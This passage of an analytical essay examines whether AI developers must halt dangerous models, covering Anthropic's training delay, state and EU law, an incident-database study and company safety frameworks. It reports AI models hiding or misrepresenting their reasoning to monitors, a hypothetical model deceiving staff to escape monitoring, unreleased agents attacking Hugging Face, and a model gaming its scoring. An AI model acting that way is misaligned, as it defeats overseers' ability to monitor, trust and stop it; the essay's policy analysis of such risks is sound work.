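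The prospectus reportedly explained the delay as protection against the theft of model weights and other intellectual property. The essay gave alignment as a further reason. Both explanations could be true, but model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company had a commercial as well as a moral reason to protect them. The prospectus also listed the possible loss of revenue and competitive position as a risk for investors, whereas the essay presented the delay as an example for the industry.

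Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by letting its embedded evaluators confirm the original start date, how it used its computers in the meantime, and what improved before training began. They could check the 14-day wait too. Someone would have to decide which research counts as safety work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more useful. Anthropic currently makes that decision itself.

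### The share price after the essay

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose from $91.88 to $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's market value, bringing it to roughly $1.42 trillion.

The essay was only one of several pieces of news that day. Funds that track MSCI indexes had to buy Anthropic's shares because the indexes were adding the company at the close of trading. The German report *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) also mentions speculation about strong November revenue and reports that Anthropic was about to announce a finding on encryption. Other technology shares rose too, including Alphabet's by 7.4%, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. The price does not show how much the delay contributed, or whether the shares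 would have risen further without it.

Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic's warnings this year have tended to come close to product launches or fundraising, though it admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. Anthropic releases models and raises money so often that almost any warning would come close to one or the other. Still, the essay appeared eleven days after the shares began trading, and a reputation for caution may be worth more to the company than six weeks of pre-training. If caution helps Anthropic raise money, cost is a weaker excuse for avoiding longer halts.

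### Who would gain from the rules

Some critics think Anthropic wants regulation because it would hold back competitors. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote in September that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, said that leading companies would write the rules and shut out everyone else.

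Regulatory capture of this kind is a real danger because testing, audits and resident evaluators cost a large company a much smaller share of its income than they cost a small one. If they cost $100 million, that would be about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but a fifth of the revenue of a challenger with $500 million. Tech Trenches adds that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted privately was weaker than the proposals in the essay, which is a reason to judge the company by the laws it lobbies for.

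But Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. The company with the best model would also lose the most from a waiting period, because it would be leaving the most valuable model idle. If Anthropic is in the lead, the waiting period would help its rivals catch up.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who could block a model, but the essay does ask for a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That is only a beginning, though Anthropic had good reason to ask for it after the government's unexplained order in June.

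Anthropic's interest in a rule is a reason to examine the details more carefully, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad. Similarly, a tyre company's interest in selling its own safer bead would not make the old bead safe.

### Employees who cannot halt the company

Anthropic's founders have the power to halt its work. Zvi explains that they together control one share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't outvote them. The company's directors must also weigh its public-benefit purpose, not only its investors' interests. Amodei and his co-founders therefore can't easily blame shareholders for a decision to continue.

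Most of the company's roughly 5,300 employees have no such power. This affects how we should judge the July letter in which AI companies' employees asked for international control over the pace of development. A junior researcher who signed it could not bring about what it asked for, so signing may have fulfilled her duty. Amodei, who also signed, could slow at least one company himself, so signing fulfilled only part of his duty.

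An employee's position is also closer to George's than the company's is. If a researcher leaves, Anthropic can probably fill the post, perhaps with someone less worried about the danger. Coxon's resignation still drew public attention and prompted two colleagues to agree with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes replies from Hubinger and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, who said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

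Hubinger and Marks warned the public without resigning. By staying, they keep their access to unreleased models and can argue inside the company for a halt. They also work on safety, which makes staying easier to justify. An engineer whose job is to make training faster would need a different reason, because her work adds directly to the danger she fears.

Resigning also does little if the warning is vague. Mrinank Sharma, who had built Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February and wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He was entitled to leave and had no duty to campaign indefinitely, but regulators can do more with a warning that describes, as far as confidentiality allows, a particular test, model or missing safeguard.

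In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release their most powerful models safely. Some thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

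The sources were anonymous, so we can't tell how many employees want training to stop, but their concern was specific enough to act on. They said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. If so, passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and the companies should want better tests before they train more capable models.

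One proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the intrusions by unreleased models support this. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Employees who want training to stop can ask their managers what conditions would lead to that decision, and report any evidence that those conditions have been met.

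Anthropic's employees could also act together. The company can replace one engineer who refuses to work on a training run, but it would struggle to replace most of the team at once. A hundred refusals that would each achieve nothing could together stop a run, just as a hundred thefts too small to notice left everyone hungry in Glover's village. Refusing would put the employees' jobs at risk, so it would be harsh to blame anyone who did not join. The employees would also need to agree on what to ask for, since a company can meet a demand for better security before a particular run much more easily than a demand to stop building AI.

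## Laws and company policies: duties to disclose and powers to stop

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decided for themselves when to halt an AI system. A law could take some of that decision away by requiring developers to stop dangerous systems or letting a public authority order them to. So far, most AI laws instead require developers to disclose information.

Suppose a developer discovers that a model it uses internally has been deceiving staff to escape monitoring, and that this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer's legal duties then depend on where it operates and which bills have become law.

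### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down completely. Perez explains that a shutdown would have had to cover the training run, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

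A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which is mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deceptive model would count as an incident, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But SB 53 neither requires the developer to stop the model nor gives the officials who receive the report the power to stop it. The psychologist treating Tarasoff's killer, by contrast, could report his threat against her to officers who were able to detain him.

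New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. In March 2026 the state repealed the original text and replaced it with a version that takes effect in January 2027. According to Perez, the new version includes a duty to report incidents, much like California's, but no binding requirement to stop a system. The state therefore appears to have dropped the ban on risky deployment before any developer had to obey it.

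California's one binding duty to cut off an AI system concerns labelling. Under the state's AI Transparency Act, a provider must revoke a company's licence within 96 hours of finding out that the company has modified the AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. Providers have no similar duty to stop a model that evades its monitors.

State laws on companion chatbots have the same gap. Twelve states require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires the chatbot to end the conversation. California's PAUSE Act, which did not become law, would have stopped a chatbot from replying after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed it. Adam Raine's parents asked a court to order a similar measure from OpenAI.

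### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct it, withdraw it from the market, disable it or recall it. A business using the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed. Not all of these duties apply yet.

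If a provider does not act, national authorities can give it at most 15 working days to fix or withdraw a system that breaks the Act's rules. If the provider misses the deadline, they must restrict or remove the system. When a system follows all the rules but is still dangerous, the authority must require the company responsible to remove the danger.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press it. A business that puts its own name on someone else's system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's legal duty. But the original developer may still run the underlying model and be better able to stop it.

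Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission's power concerns models on the market, so it is poorly suited to the deceptive internal model and would have done little about the unreleased OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

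Developers can also sign a voluntary code of practice, in which they promise to withhold or withdraw a model if they themselves judge its risks to be unacceptable.

### A proposed American power to stop

In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off a user, suspend a dangerous pattern of use and shut the system down. After an incident defined in the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records so that investigators could find out what happened. Congress had not passed the bill by October.

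| Text | What a developer that knows of a danger must do | Who can order a halt under it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and be able to shut it down | No agency |
| SB 53, and the revised RAISE Act from 2027 | Report critical incidents | No agency |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | National authorities |
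| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission, for models on the market |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Be able to stop the system in several ways | The Secretary of Homeland Security |

Of the forty laws, policies and other instruments in Perez's survey, only seven contain binding requirements to stop. They come from the EU, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. He considers Vietnam's the most complete of the national laws. After a serious incident, developers there must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can order a suspension.

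### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He coded 1,400 incidents and excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm. He found no stop in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%. He did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete, such as when a shopping mall took its security robots out of service a few days after one ran into and hurt a small child.

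Companies' own decisions accounted for 76 of the 241 stops. Regulators and other officials ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, someone had a way to stop it and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had both the technology and the legal authority to carry it out. Perez judged that technology was missing in 126 of these and legal authority in 506. American courts, for example, kept using a program called COMPAS to predict reoffending despite evidence that it was inaccurate and racially biased. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and withdrawing it.

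The pattern reverses for the systems most like OpenAI's agents. Technology was the missing element in 30 of the 35 cases where the AI acted over several steps with little supervision, and in 51 of the 64 cases of physical harm. A government with the power to order a halt might therefore find that the developer had no reliable way to carry it out, which is a good reason to require developers to have that capability as well.

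Perez did not read and code every incident himself. He had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, apply the same written rules without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but most cases had no stop, so they would often have agreed by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

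Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance would have produced about 63% agreement. The models' answers on whether a stop had been feasible matched in 60% of cases, and kappa was 0.32, which implies about 41% agreement by chance. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer is as common as "no stop" was here, but feasibility was clearly difficult to judge.

Perez settled disagreements between the models by rules he had set in advance, and decided the ones about autonomous systems and physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, mostly hard ones, and changed five, so two models can evidently make the same mistake.

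The split between missing authority and missing technology is the least secure finding. Perez has no figure for how well the models agreed on it, and under his rules, harms from deepfakes and similar content counted as legal gaps, even though reliably screening out such content in advance is not technically feasible. If 190 of the 506 legal gaps were actually technical, the two kinds would be equally common. The finding that 80% of incidents had no stop is firmer, but it does not mean that 80% of dangerous systems go unstopped, because a case in which a developer quietly halts a system before it harms anyone is unlikely to reach the database.

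### What companies have promised

In the United States, a halt depends largely on what developers have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. One criterion was whether the company had a clear policy of pausing development when it could not achieve the safeguards it needed. Four companies scored 50% on this, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

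| Company scoring 50% | What it promised | What weakened the promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To halt further development at its Critical threshold | Nothing about withdrawing a released model |
| Anthropic | To pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording about models already in use |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the threat |
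| xAI | That it "may" temporarily shut a system down | Applies only if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

These scores measure what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Perez mentions two halts that Anthropic disclosed only in August 2026. In February the company undid part of Mythos Preview's training after finding that the model was gaming its scoring, and in April it froze some of its reinforcement learning environments. Stelling and colleagues could not have credited Anthropic for halts that nobody outside the company knew about.

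While Stelling and colleagues were finishing their evaluation, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. Under its July 2026 policy, it promises to delay development as needed in two of three scenarios about its competitors. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework provides for withholding a model with unacceptable risks, but not for stopping one already running. Perez found that none of the frameworks requires the company to build the ability to stop a running model. OpenAI's September guidelines on pausing training come closer to requiring this, but they are separate from its framework.

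Stelling and colleagues also found clauses that let a company judge its risks against those its competitors already pose. Anthropic's framework, for example, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If every company has such a clause, one company's release of a dangerous model without safeguards can allow all the others to lower theirs.

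SB 53 gives these documents some legal force, since a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That is a small sum for the largest developers; Anthropic took in roughly that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that says only that it "may" pause is unlikely to violate its framework by not pausing. Zvi adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy separately. California may therefore be unable to enforce the promises that the public knows best.

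### Amodei's proposals and the White House Accord

In June 2025 Amodei wanted a national law requiring developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported that he said the leading companies already did this voluntarily but might have less reason to continue as their models became more powerful.

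A year later, Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he cited Mythos Preview as evidence that frontier models threatened banks, infrastructure and national security. He called for independent tests of the most capable models and for a government agency that could block or withdraw those with unacceptable risks. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects aircraft designs before the aircraft may fly.

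In his November essay, he proposes involving the government earlier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes proposals for mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and for safety thresholds that companies must meet before making models more capable. The government could also block models it judged unsafe. Under rules like these, the developer of the deceptive model might have to satisfy the government before training a successor. Representative Greg Casar thinks these proposals are too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligent AI.

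The White House Accord on Super Intelligence requires much less. Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Under the Accord, each company should have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and contains nothing about halting a system. An auditor might discover the deceptive model and tell the board, which could let it keep running without breaking the Accord. The signatories said it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

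### Objections to a government power to stop

Critics of Amodei's plan worry about who would control the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. A captured agency could block a rival's safe model, or approve a dangerous one because its developer had powerful friends.

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019 and Europe's regulator followed the next day. The FAA acted on 13 March, last among the world's main aviation regulators. Passengers were safer because they did not depend on one agency. Amodei similarly wants a federal AI law to set a minimum and leave states mostly free to go further. Having several regulators guards against one that is too lenient, but it does not help a company whose safe model an agency has wrongly blocked.

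The unexplained order against Anthropic's models in June shows why companies fear arbitrary decisions, and going to court may not help them much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government replaced the ban with another that had the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this did not violate the judge's order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

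Perez would limit an agency's emergency orders more tightly. Each order would have to identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons and set conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short time unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and affected companies could ask for a prompt review. Under such rules, Anthropic would have known in June what it had to fix. The government might still issue a mistaken order, but it would soon have to defend that order in public.

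The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) points out that small developers would also find the tests and audits harder to afford. Anthropic's June proposal covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A company that earned $400 million and spent $900 million would be exempt, however dangerous its model. Anthropic suggests reviewing the limits every year and eventually basing them on what models can do. That would close the gap, but small developers with capable models would then have to pay for the tests. If a small company's model could help someone attack a power grid, it should still be tested, with a subsidy to help the company pay.

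### Whether disclosure is enough

The best argument for requiring only disclosure is that legislators do not yet know what else to require. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, would make large developers publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, without regulating how they build AI. It would also bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years while Congress learned more. Amodei similarly said he had supported transparency laws first because the risks had not been clear enough for precise rules.

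Disclosure can also change what companies do, as it did for the advisers who refused conflicts of interest they would have had to reveal. And a power to stop a system is of little use without disclosure. An agency that never sees a developer's test results can't tell which model to block, and may block the wrong one or none. So a legislature that intends to create such a power later has good reason to require disclosure first.

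Disclosure is much less useful if nobody can act on it. Officials in California could receive a report about the deceptive model within a day but might lack the expertise to assess it. Courts could order compensation for people the model later injured, but compensation comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

A developer that files its report would have done its duty under SB 53, but courts generally treat obeying a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, not as proof of it. If the developer left the model running and the model attacked a hospital, the hospital could still argue that a reasonable company would have switched it off. Even Hyperdimensional's proposal relies on ordinary liability of this kind. Amodei agrees that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from being sued.

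Congress could grant immunity to developers that disclose a danger, as California does for therapists who warn both the victim and the police. A developer could then avoid liability by warning about a danger it could have ended.

A law that requires only disclosure does not settle what a developer morally ought to do. Legislators may leave out a duty to halt because they lack evidence or the votes to pass it. They wrote SB 53 without knowing about this particular model, whereas its developer knows that the model has been deceiving staff and that a catastrophe has become more likely. The developer can switch the model off before filing the report.
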